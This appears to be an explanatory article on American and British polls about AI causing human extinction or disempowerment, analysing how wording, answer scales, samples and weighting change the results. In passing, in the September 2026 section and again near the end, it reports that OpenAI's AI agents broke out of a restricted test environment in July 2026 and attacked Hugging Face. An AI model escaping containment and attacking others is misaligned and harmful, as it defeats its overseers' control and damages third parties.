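# Public opinion on human extinction and disempowerment by AI, and how question wording changes it

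## What the polls measure and how wording can change an answer

Pollsters, especially in the United States and Britain, have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or leave people alive but no longer in charge. Journalists, campaigners and policymakers cite the results as evidence of what the public believes and would support. The results vary widely. When *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked people to list three likely causes of human extinction, an estimated 9% of British adults named AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two years of AI progress and the different country might explain some of that gap, but they can't explain the gap between Quinnipiac's result and that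 of an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published about a week later. In that poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.

Extinction means the death of all humans. Disempowerment means the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. It is one way disempowerment could happen, and a person can expect it without expecting anybody to die. Poll questions tend to use looser words, such as a threat to "human survival" or "the end of the human race". Somebody who pictures a ruined civilisation with a few million survivors could honestly say yes to a question with the first wording and no to one with the second.

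### Belief, concern and priority

Reports of polls often conflate five things: believing an outcome is likely, being concerned about it, thinking of it without a prompt, ranking it above other issues, and supporting a policy. A person can do any one of these without doing the others.

People can think an event is likely without being concerned about it, and the reverse. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction, with separate questions for likelihood and concern. An act of God seemed at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity to 62% of respondents, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the figures were nearly equal, at 44% and 46%. A religious believer might expect an act of God to end humanity without worrying about it. It also makes sense to worry about an unlikely disaster, as people do when they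 check the stove despite thinking a fire is improbable. So a respondent who says she is "very concerned" that AI could end humanity may be expressing how likely she thinks it is, or how bad it would be.

Elsey and Moss's blank spaces measure what comes to mind. A respondent who thinks extinction from AI is quite possible will still leave it out if she has filled her three spaces with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Researchers use "salience" to mean how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people rank it against others.

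The gap between thinking AI will probably cause human extinction and ranking AI as a top issue is widest in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the American magazine The Argument. Of those voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so only about 2% did both. The other 4% who ranked AI highly presumably had jobs or something else in mind.

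People can support a policy on AI without believing that AI is likely to end humanity. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 57% of those asked the plainest version of the question supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, while 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, so some supporters of the pause must have had other reasons.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies. They found that 88% of the questions dealt with what people know or think about AI, 7% with what they do and 4% with what they feel. They caution that knowing how concerned people are does not tell us how they will vote. They also judge the polls on AI risks available by January 2025 "not particularly useful yet" for a solid understanding of public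 thinking.

### How wording moves an answer

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question or message is presented, when its substance stays the same. Pollsters can produce one in several ways, often without meaning to.

The most obvious influence on a poll's headline figure is the answer scale and where the headline writer divides it. Suppose that 10% of people call extinction from AI very likely, 20% somewhat likely, 45% not very likely and 25% not at all likely. "Three in ten expect AI to wipe us out" and "three quarters see some chance that AI will wipe us out" are both fair headlines. In the 2018 survey behind the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*, 573 Americans chose among seven probability bands for AI causing widespread harm within ten years. A headline could report 28% by counting the bands above 60%, 47% by counting from 40% upwards,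 or 63% by counting from 20% upwards. Headlines also leave out middle options. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% called the two equal. Without the 43%, the result sounds like two pessimists for every optimist.

Agree/disagree questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. For example, if 60% of one half of a sample agreed that "AI will one day threaten human survival" and 55% of the other half agreed that "AI will never threaten human survival", the total would be 115%, so at least 15% of people would apparently have agreed with both. The Centre for the Governance of AI used a similar format in an experiment where 84% of respondents agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management". Nobody in that experiment heard the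 opposite statement, so we don't know how much acquiescence contributed to the 84%. Pollsters can avoid this problem by offering two opposed statements and asking which comes closer to the respondent's view.

Question order matters because earlier questions bring to mind things that people then use in later answers. A respondent who has just answered five questions about deepfakes, job losses and rogue weapons will probably be more pessimistic about extinction than one who is asked about extinction first. Dreksler and colleagues add that people try to stay consistent with their earlier answers. They also warn about definitions and arguments inside a question, which people tend to leave out when they later quote the percentage.

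Order effects do not always appear. YouGov's first poll on the subject, of 20,810 American adults in early April 2023, put the extinction question after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After critics objected, YouGov ran a second poll that dropped the question about overtaking human intelligence, moved the "profound risks" question after the extinction questions, and let people say first that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. This suggests that the earlier questions had little effect, but YouGov changed several things at once, and the effects of those changes could have cancelled out.

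A "don't know" option lets people without a view say so. If a poll asks only "Will AI cause human extinction this century, yes or no?", the fifth of the public who have never considered it must guess, refuse or say whatever sounds sensible. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, only 11% of questions offered the option. They also report a 2022 test by the pollster Ipsos in which 12% of people claimed to know at least a fair amount about a political candidate who did not exist. How analysts treat "don't know" answers also affects the result. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's question on widespread harm, 9% said they did not know. Leaving them out raises the share who put the chance at 40% or higher from 47% to 52%, a majority.

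Naming a risk can create concern about it. Someone who worries about war and the climate but has never thought of AI as a danger may well answer "somewhat" to "How worried are you that AI will end humanity?" YouGov's second poll contains a hint of this. Before respondents saw a list of causes, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. After they saw it, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race and 46% about AI doing so. These figures can't be read as probabilities, because humanity can't be more likely to be ended by nuclear weapons than to end at all. Elsey and Moss suggest that naming AI might matter because people had never thought of it as a cause of extinction but find it plausible when they hear it, or because they had thought of it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly. A poll would produce the same percentage whether naming AI created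 the concern or made people willing to admit it.

Some respondents answer carelessly, clicking at random, saying yes to everything or giving silly replies for fun. Dreksler and colleagues put bizarre answers at around 4%, a figure familiar from polls asking whether lizardmen control the world. They also cite work by the Pew Research Center in which 4–7% of respondents from online opt-in sources gave bogus answers, which tended to be positive. Such answers distort results most when few people hold the belief in question. If 4% of a sample say yes to every question and 60% of everybody else hold a belief, the poll will show about 62%, which is a small error. If only 2% of everybody else hold it, the poll will show about 6%, three times the true share. This alone is reason to doubt any finding that a few percent of the public are certain of extinction within a few years.

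People picture different things when they are asked about "AI". For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether they agreed with a statement from an Ipsos poll that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. It then used an AI interviewer to find out what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT and of their own daily use. Among people who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven's conclusion that what people had in mind entirely determined the outcome goes too far, because the study did not assign people to think about society, and those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to do so. Still, a respondent who pictures a chatbot drafting emails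 is surely answering a different question about extinction from one who pictures an autonomous weapon.

### Samples, weights and split ballots

Most of these polls use online opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The polling company picks members whose demographics resemble the population's, then weights the answers so that groups with too few members in the sample count for more. If graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the country, each graduate's answer counts as two thirds of a response and each non-graduate's as one and a third. Weighting often changes the results little. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's question on widespread harm, the weighted and raw percentages always differ by less than a percentage point.

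Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster includes. YouGov's 2023 weights included age, education and past vote, but not use of AI. Yet 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. People who join online panels may use AI more than others of the same age and education. If they do, the panel will overstate the public's concern, and the weights will not correct this. Probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, guard better against this problem. They are also expensive, and Dreksler and colleagues found them in only 18% of the 112 studies they could classify, while 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments.

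Weighting also reduces precision. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) states a margin of error of 2.5 points for a weighted sample of 2,051 adults. The standard formula for a simple random sample of that size gives 2.2 points. Weighting probably explains the difference, which is equivalent to losing about a quarter of the interviews.

The best way to isolate the effect of wording is a split-ballot experiment, in which the pollster randomly gives respondents different wordings. Because of the randomization, the groups should be alike in everything else, including traits that nobody measured. A skewed panel also does less harm here. If its members worry about AI more than the public does, they do so in both groups, and the difference between the groups can still be right, provided that worriers react to the change of wording much as other people do.

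What chance does to the difference is a matter of arithmetic. Take two random halves of 500 people each, with answers near 50%. The 95% margin on the gap between them is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 1.96 × √0.001 ≈ 0.062,

or about 6 points. The margin on a single percentage from all 1,000 people is about 3. Splitting the sample doubles it, because each half is smaller and both halves wobble. A gap of 52% against 48% is therefore no evidence that the wording mattered, and no evidence that it didn't. Even a true effect of 6 points would fall inside the margin about half the time. To bring the margin down to 3 points a pollster needs roughly 2,100 people in each half, and weighting pushes the requirement higher still. Near 10% the answers vary less, and halves of 500 give a margin of just under 4 points.

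YouGov ran a split ballot on the proposed pause in its second poll of April 2023. About a third of the 1,000 respondents got the question alone, a third got it with a mention of an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders, and a third got the letter together with its critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. YouGov interpreted this as little effect from wording, which is reasonable, but with groups of that size the margin of error on each difference is between 7 and 8 points, so a real effect of 4 or 5 points would most likely have gone undetected.

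The same episode shows why separate polls should not be compared. The version citing the letter drew 69% support in YouGov's first poll and 61% in the second, days later. The wording was identical, so it cannot explain any of this 8-point drop, which is twice the largest gap between wordings. The open letter was more recent news during the first poll, the pause question came at a different place in the questionnaire, and the first sample included adults who were not citizens.

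Most comparisons between published polls are less controlled than that. In March 2026 YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, while in Quinnipiac's September poll 73% were concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival. The questions differed in the threat they named and in how certain and severe it was. The polls also used separate samples and were six months apart, with new events in the news between them. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 32-point gap, and without putting the questions to random halves of a single sample, we can't tell how much each one did.

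## The American polls of September 2026

In September 2026, during a run of alarming news about AI, several pollsters asked Americans about the danger it poses to humanity. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) broke out of a restricted environment where the AI company OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Russian newspaper Kommersant cites that attack as one reason for the alarm. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that on 8 September a researcher publicly resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea,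 while President Trump dismissed the warnings.

Public First, a research company in London, began questioning Americans for the news outlet Politico the next day. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 2,064 adults answered online between 13 and 15 September. CBS News published its poll on 18 September. Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. The survey was probably done by telephone, since live interviewers called random landlines and cell phones for Quinnipiac's July survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

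| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online, ±2.2 points | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% very small, 7% none, 15% no answer |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
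| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, probably by telephone, ±3.5 points | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

The margins of error aren't directly comparable. Public First's 2.2 points is what the formula for a simple random sample of 2,064 people gives, so it seems to make no allowance for weighting. The same formula gives 2.8 points for Quinnipiac's 1,202 people. Quinnipiac reports 3.5 points, the margin for a simple random sample about a third smaller, so its poll looks less precise than it would under that formula. Quinnipiac's random dialling also gives most of the population some chance of selection, though many people don't answer calls from strangers.

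### One scale, four headlines

The Politico poll shows how much depends on where a headline writer divides the scale. The fullest set of answers appears in Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, which includes the 15% who could not answer. Counting down from the most worried answer gives four totals:

- 17% think it almost certain that AI will destroy humanity.
- 37% see at least a significant risk (17 + 20).
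- 63% see at least a moderate risk (17 + 20 + 26).
- 78% see at least a very small risk (17 + 20 + 26 + 15).

All four are accurate, and so is a more reassuring headline, that more Americans rate the risk as moderate at most than rate it as significant or worse. The answers "moderate", "very small" and "none" add up to 48%.

Politico's 63% counts everyone who rated the risk "moderate" or higher. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day." Read literally, that sentence describes the 78%, because someone who sees even a very small risk thinks that AI could do it. Many readers will take "could" to mean something like "may well", and in that sense 63% is probably too high. The Common Dreams headline also presents a judgement about risk as fear, and Landymore's presents it as terror.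 But the scale measured only how large people thought the risk was, and 26 of the 63 points came from people who chose "moderate", which a person can do while feeling quite calm about the risk.

The scale also makes it hard to tell what probability respondents had in mind. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 60% has no obvious answer to choose, because "almost certain" is too strong and "significant" is a strange word for something more likely than not. A nuclear engineer might call even a 1% risk of catastrophe significant. Numerical bands, like those in the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey, would avoid this problem, but respondents would have to put a number on something many of them have never thought about.

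The Politico poll is close to others if we count only the answers higher on its scale. The 37% who saw at least a significant risk is near the 33% who saw a "high risk" of extinction in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of early October. In the poll that The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. The questions and samples differ too much for us to interpret gaps of 4 or 10 points. Still, the three results suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of Americans will choose an answer that clearly expresses a large risk of extinction, well below 63%.

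The 17% who were almost certain are harder to interpret. Some of them must be careless respondents, who turn up in any opt-in online sample. Trump and Harris voters chose "almost certain" equally often, which fits this explanation because random clicking should not depend on politics. But carelessness alone would not produce 17% unless this sample was unusually bad. Some people may have been expressing alarm rather than making a forecast, which would be natural in the week after Amodei's essay.

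### Concern that AI could threaten survival

Quinnipiac's 73% is higher than three of the four Politico totals. One likely reason is that people can tell Quinnipiac they are concerned even if they think the risk is very small. A woman who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone would probably choose "very small" on Politico's scale and not be counted in the 63%. She could still reasonably tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. She would then be counted in the 73%.

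The verb "threaten" also matters, because AI could threaten human survival without ending it, as nuclear weapons did during the Cuban missile crisis. A respondent who is sure that people would regain control in time can still be concerned about the threat.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, also from September, reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Like Quinnipiac, YouGov asked how concerned people were, but about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". If moderates fell between the two groups, the national figure was at least 12 points below Quinnipiac's. YouGov's question has also allowed people to say they are unsure, but this probably does not explain the whole gap. Even if a tenth of liberals were unsure, leaving them out would raise concern among liberals only to about 68%,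 still below Quinnipiac's figure for the whole country. The most likely explanation is that more people express concern when the wording is "could potentially threaten" than when it is "will cause the end". The comparison is rough, though, because the polls also differed in other ways, such as their samples and probably how they reached people.

The word "concerned" may have a smaller effect. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, nearly as many people said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity as said they were concerned about it. This is weak evidence, because the same people answered both questions and may have tried to be consistent, but it doesn't suggest that asking about concern instead of likelihood adds 20 or 30 points.

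Asking about one specific danger may also prompt concern that people would not otherwise mention. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked. Of those, 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Anyone concerned that AI could threaten human survival is presumably concerned about advances in AI, so the share who ticked "concerned" should be at least as high as Quinnipiac's 73%. The six months between the polls might explain some of the gap, and the format probably explains the rest. YouGov's respondents had to pick "concerned" out of a list, whereas a question that begins "How concerned are you?" encourages people to answer at least "somewhat".

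People with no opinion complicate the comparison between Quinnipiac and Politico. In the Politico poll 15% gave no answer on the risk, while Quinnipiac's four answers add up to 98%, which leaves only about 2%. Among people who did answer, the share seeing at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll was

63 / (100 − 15) ≈ 74%,

and the share very or somewhat concerned in Quinnipiac's was

73 / (38 + 35 + 14 + 11) ≈ 74%.

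The 10-point gap between the two headline figures disappears if we leave out people without an opinion. This could be a coincidence. Leaving them out also assumes that they would have split like everyone else if pressed, and I expect people who have never thought about the question to be less worried. Still, "somewhat concerned" and "moderate risk" may be about equally easy answers to give. Quinnipiac's wording makes the most difference when we compare it with stronger answers such as "significant risk", "high risk" or "likely".

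### People misusing AI and AI acting on its own

A respondent can fear for human survival without expecting AI to attack people on its own, because people might use it to build a weapon or start a war. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose AI used by humans to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion. Many of the 73% who were concerned about survival may therefore have been thinking of people misusing AI, which need not involve any loss of control over it.

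Quinnipiac asked people to choose which worried them more, AI acting on its own or humans misusing it. A third chose AI acting on its own, but the share who worry about it may be larger, because the 52% who chose misuse could include people very worried about both. CBS News reported worry about each danger separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about what people would use the models to do. Misuse was the more common worry in both polls. Quinnipiac's results don't support the comment in its press release that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse, because the poll measured how many people worried more about misuse, not how much more they worried.

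Distrust of the people in charge may be part of the reason. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% did not have much. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. These views are compatible, because people who believe a chief executive's warning that his product might kill everyone have good reason to distrust him if he keeps building it.

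### Differences between parties

The size of the gap between Trump and Harris voters also depends on where one divides the scale. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's answers by vote in the 2024 presidential election. "Almost certain" drew 17% of each side. Adding "significant" brings the totals to 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters, and adding "moderate" brings them to 61% and 72%. So the same question can support a story about Americans united in dread or one about a gap of around 10 points. (The Express Tribune gives the last pair as 60% and 70%. Rounding could explain the first difference but not quite the second.)

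The gap was wider when pollsters asked about AI's risks in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, based on a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. "The risks of AI" includes job losses, surveillance and other harms, and a Republican who worries about extinction may think the rest are exaggerated. The groups also differ because YouGov sorted people by party and Politico by past vote. Trump's dismissal of the warnings might have made some of his supporters reluctant to call the risks very serious, but none of these polls tested that.

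Politico's poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with 12,407 adults across the six countries. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that 50.8% of people in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany see the risks of AI. These figures almost certainly measure support for pausing AI development instead, because 48% of Americans in the poll favoured a pause and no way of dividing the risk scale gives 47.7%. The article's figure for Spain, 39.8%, is explicitly the share who want development to continue. The percentages therefore don't show whether Britons or Germans are as likely as Americans to think AI could destroy humanity.

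### Whether concern has risen since 2023

A rise in concern between two polls means little if the wording also changed. The longest series on extinction with constant wording is YouGov's question about AI ending the human race. In early April 2023, when YouGov first asked it, 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). On 20 November, 43% of 1,989 adults were (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports that the figure was 36% among 1,110 adults YouGov surveyed between 27 November and 3 December 2024.

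The 10-point fall between the first and last of these results is too large to be explained by chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, or somewhat more with weighting. AI systems were improving quickly over the same period, so public concern about extinction doesn't simply follow what the technology can do. Concern may have fallen because the first poll came within days of the open letter calling for a pause, and the attention had since faded. Another possible reason is that the 2024 survey also asked about jobs and the economy, though YouGov's two polls of April 2023 gave little sign that changes in the surrounding questions matter.

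Concern then rose again, with YouGov reporting an increase between March and June 2025. By September 2026, concern among liberals had reached 61%, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about three in ten adults and nobody else changed their minds, the 19-point rise among liberals would add just under 6 points to the national figure and take it to around 50%. That would be a small increase since April 2023 but a large one since December 2024, so descriptions of the trend need to give a starting date.

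The rise among liberals may have happened because individual liberals changed their minds, or because some people already worried about AI started calling themselves liberal, perhaps for unrelated reasons. YouGov questioned different people each time, so its series can't separate the two explanations. YouGov's March 2026 question about "a technology" ending the human race does not belong in the series, because respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

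More general unease about AI has followed a different path. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the share who were more concerned:

| Year | More concerned than excited |
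|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% |

Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The plateau since then might hide growing alarm, because a person who goes from mildly uneasy to frightened gives Pew the same answer both times. Pew finished its latest round on 28 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings in September, so its results don't show how people reacted to either.

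Quinnipiac did ask its question about everyday life both before and after those events. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good in everyday life. The figure was 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and 53% in late September. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the rise in pessimism may therefore have come from people forming a view for the first time. The 2-point change after March is well within the margin of error, so the news of July and September may have had little effect on what people expected in their own lives. It could still have made them more worried about extinction, since a person can find AI useful at work and also believe that it may one day kill everyone.

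None of these pollsters asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after Amodei's essay, so we can't tell from the polls how much of September's concern came from that month's news. Public attention to AI continued after September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, published on 8 October, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. People can hold that view because of jobs, schools or electricity bills rather than extinction.

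## Agreeing that extinction is a priority and naming AI unprompted

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for AI experts and public figures to sign. According to the statement, reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and it gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples of those. The signatories included leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Between June and October 2023, pollsters asked people in nine countries whether they agreed with the statement, and between 40% and 70% did.

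Far fewer people name AI unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* asked 350 Americans in April 2023 to name three events that could cause human extinction, and 12% mentioned AI.

### Agreement with the CAIS statement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran the earliest of these polls on 2 and 3 June 2023. It recruited 2,503 American adults through the online panel Prolific and analysed the 2,407 who answered its questions and passed attention checks. It estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. To produce these national estimates, it modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then weighted the model's prediction for each combination of those traits by that combination's share of the adult population.

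The same people also said whether they supported or opposed the statement, some before answering the agree/disagree version and others after. Support was 58%, almost identical to agreement, but opposition was 22%, 4 points lower than disagreement, and the neutral share rose from 12% to 18%. So a few percent of Americans apparently disagreed with the statement without opposing it. Someone might think "global priority" is too strong, for example, and still be glad that somebody is working on the problem. The true effect of the format may be larger, since everyone answered both questions and may have tried to be consistent. The comparison doesn't show whether acquiescence affected the answers, because both formats presented the same statement and neither presented an opposing one.

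Agreement was higher, at 70%, in a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters from 18 to 21 July, according to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The Institute, which commissioned the poll and used the results to announce its launch, advocates regulating AI. Dupont (2023), in *AI Safety*, reported a Public First poll of about 2,000 adults in Britain in which 48% agreed and 12% disagreed. In October, Deltapoll put the statement to more than 1,000 adults in each of nine countries for the British government. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*.

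For the polls with figures on both sides, the last column below shows agreement among people who either agreed or disagreed.

| Respondents | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or no view | Agreement among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, June 2023 | 59% | 26% | 15% | 69% |
| UK adults, August–September 2023 | 48% | 12% | 40% | 80% |
| German adults, October 2023 | 40% | up to 13% | at least 47% | at least 75% |
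| South Korean adults, October 2023 | 56% | up to 13% | at least 31% | at least 81% |

Germans seem the least convinced when all respondents are counted, but among those who took a side, a larger share of Germans agreed than of Americans in June. Much of the difference between these polls comes from how many people stayed neutral, which depends partly on how much the answer scale encourages a neutral response.

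The United States was one of the nine countries in October, so at most 56% of Americans agreed then and at most 13% disagreed. Both figures are lower than in June, and disagreement at least halved. A change of opinion is an unlikely explanation, because people on both sides would have had to become neutral within four months. More likely, the October poll made it easier to give a neutral answer, or Prolific's members, who answer surveys regularly, are more willing than other people to take a position.

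The answer scale might also explain the 70% in July. That is 11 points above the June figure, too large a difference to be chance, but almost the same as the 69% in the last column. If the July question had no neutral answer, opinion could have been the same in both polls. This is a guess, because the Institute's press release gives only the share who agreed. The July poll also covered only voters, who may be more likely than other adults to have a view.

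Agreement also depends on who answers. In a 2024 survey of around 300 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% thought that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Their age may explain some of this, since Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, though it estimated that most people of that age still agreed. Familiarity with AI is a poor explanation, because although almost 90% of the students used generative AI, frequent users in YouGov's April 2023 poll were more concerned about extinction than people who never used it. The students may have answered a stronger question. A summary of the results describes the view as giving AI "the same urgency" as pandemics and nuclear war, and a student could consider all three global priorities without thinking them equally urgent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found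 93% agreement among 89 people who came to a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, more than double the share among the undergraduates.

The Institute's poll also asked about accidental catastrophes, threats to the human race and slowing AI down, and these questions could have raised agreement. But YouGov's two polls of April 2023 showed little sign of such an effect, so it would be rash to attribute the 11-point difference between June and July to these questions.

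People may also agree with the statement because they defer to the scientists and executives who signed it. None of these polls tested this by telling a random half of respondents about the signatories. The closest evidence is from YouGov's experiment on a six-month pause in AI development, in which mentioning the technology leaders who had called for the pause made no clear difference to support. Knowing that executives signed might even lower agreement, since 45% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies.

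### Why people disagreed

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher assigned each comment to one or more themes, and another reviewed the results.

| Theme | Share of dissenters |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
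| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common objection was to the ranking, which people can dispute without having a view on whether AI could kill everyone. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and many others mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out. Only about 80 people, or 7% of the whole sample, wrote that AI would not cause extinction. More people probably believed this, because the researchers counted only explicit claims and would not have included a comment that AI is "nothing to worry about".

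The June poll also suggests that many people who disagreed with the statement thought extinction was possible. When Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, an estimated 13% of adults answered zero. Since 26% disagreed with the statement, at least half of them must have given a higher number.

One problem is that the word "alongside" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that a reader could take the statement to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it is in roughly the same class, or just that it is among the risks a government should address. A person could reject the first meaning and accept the third. So although the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics makes clear that the signatories aren't talking about job losses, it may also reduce agreement among people who take AI risk fairly seriously. Nobody has tested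 this by showing half of a sample the statement without the comparison.

People who said that AI was not yet a threat often treated this as reason enough not to make it a priority now. One said they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that this hadn't happened. These people may also have assumed that AI would improve slowly, or that governments would have time to react, but few said so. Several people argued that AI does only what humans program it to do, which is less convincing since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company.

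Younger dissenters were more likely to name other priorities, at 43.3% compared with 27.8% of older ones. Half of the dissenters were 30 or under, so the older group included people in their thirties. The gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0027), though Rethink Priorities was exploring the data for differences and recommends checking it in a larger sample. It fits the June result that the youngest adults disagreed most. Some of them probably rejected the statement because they were more worried about the climate, not because they were unconcerned about AI.

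The explanations may also be unreliable, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, because people often don't know why they hold an opinion and produce a reason when asked. Someone who finds the idea of killer robots embarrassing might give the more respectable-sounding reason that climate change is more urgent.

### Naming causes of extinction

Open questions show how many people name AI without being given a statement or list that mentions it. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Elsey and Moss surveyed 1,452 British adults for Rethink Priorities, asking them to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. After weighting the responses, they estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroid strikes, 10% natural disasters and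 9% AI.

The researchers drew up about twenty categories for the thousands of written answers, based partly on a pilot study. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned each answer to a category and then checked the assignment separately, and people reviewed the results. An answer of "robots" counted as AI, but "technology" had its own category, even if the person had AI in mind. "Nuclear war" wouldn't count as AI either, even from someone who expects AI to start the war. Climate change came first in the ranking only because the researchers separated nuclear weapons from war in general. Combined, war and weapons of mass destruction reached 75%, ahead of 65% for climate change and other environmental problems.

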